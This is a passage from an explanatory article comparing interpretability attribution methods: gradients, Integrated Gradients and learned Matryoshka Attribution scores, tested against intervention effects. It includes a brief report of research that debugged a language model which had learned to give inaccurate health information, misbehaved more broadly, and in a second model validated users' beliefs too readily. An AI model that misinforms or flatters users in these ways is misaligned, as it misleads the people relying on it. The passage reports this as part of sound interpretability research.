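| Gradient, zero | Average signal | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Gradient, average signal | Average signal | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Gradient, other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero | Zero | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero | Average signal | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, average signal | Average signal | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
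| Integrated Gradients, other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

For moving stripes, both methods' zero-based scores tracked the effects of setting connections to zero, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.78. Two rankings that correlate this strongly with the same effects must have a correlation of at least 0.42 with each other, so the methods agreed because both were right about this intervention. Despite that agreement, neither ranking was much use for predicting the effects of replacing a connection's signal with the average signal.

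Noise among unimportant connections does not fully explain the low correlations. When Dhawan compared only connections among the 100 most important, matching the gradient scores to the average-signal intervention raised the correlation from 0.13 to 0.78.

Matched Integrated Gradients predicted the measured effects less accurately than the plain gradient, probably because it still didn't fully match the intervention. Its path changes all 604 connections together, while each measured effect comes from changing one. The plain gradient is closer to the intervention because it describes small changes to a single connection in the intact network.

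AUROC stayed above 0.91 even for mismatched scores, so the most important connections usually ranked high whatever the intervention. But a method's top 20 connections included only about 9 to 13 of the true top 20. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the list is a useful place to start, but it misses many important connections.

Even a perfect ranking of connections by their individual effects does not identify a set that works alone. Dhawan kept the highest-ranked connections, set the others to zero, and checked whether the network still responded correctly to at least six of eight test films. Meeting that threshold took a median of 320 connections, whether they were ranked by Integrated Gradients or by their measured effects.

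In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used attributions to shortlist features to test in a much larger model. This language model had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to misbehave more broadly. They ranked a sparse autoencoder's features by a gradient estimate of how much each one favoured misaligned responses over acceptable ones, and steered the model with the top 100. More of these features changed the misbehaviour than of the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one.

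The same feature, which the researchers associated with provocative language, had the highest attribution in a second experiment, on a model that validated users' beliefs too readily. Of the features they tested, it was also the most effective at producing either kind of misbehaviour. Unlike the scores in the GPT-2 study, these attributions explained the language model's own responses, which may be why they predicted steering effects better. The experiment did not compare attribution methods, so it provides no evidence about agreement between them.

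### Learning the scores from interventions

Another approach is to learn the scores by intervening on the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, start with equal scores for every internal part and repeat four steps:

1. Choose at random how many parts to keep, k.
2. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Mix each part's activation with its activation on a contrasting input, using more of the contrasting one where the weight is low.
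4. Adjust the scores so that the model better preserves its original answer.

Since k keeps changing, the scores must produce a good selection at every size. After a single step of simple training, the expected scores are a version of Integrated Gradients, an older method. Further training lets them reflect how the parts work together. Arora and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem does not cover their scores, which need not add up to the output.

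Arora and colleagues' method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps the highest-scored parts and measures how far they preserve the model's preference for the correct answer. It scored 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. A selection that reproduced the full model at every size would score about 1, and higher values mean that the selected parts exaggerate the preference, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and also measure how few parts the model needs to keep choosing the correct answer. On that measure, their method beat Integrated Gradients for some kinds of parts and came close behind for others.

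The training closely resembles the test, so the high score is good evidence that the method predicts the effects of this kind of intervention, but weaker evidence about other kinds. The scores also describe a whole set of examples, so a loan applicant could not learn from them what drove one decision.

Arora and colleagues also compared the rankings from different methods. The methods mostly agreed about attention heads and disagreed mainly about MLP blocks. For the MLP blocks, the stronger methods, including direct intervention on one part at a time, gave rankings similar to those from the learned scores, while the weaker gradient methods gave different ones. Agreement did accompany accuracy among the stronger methods, but the benchmark's interventions were needed to identify those methods.
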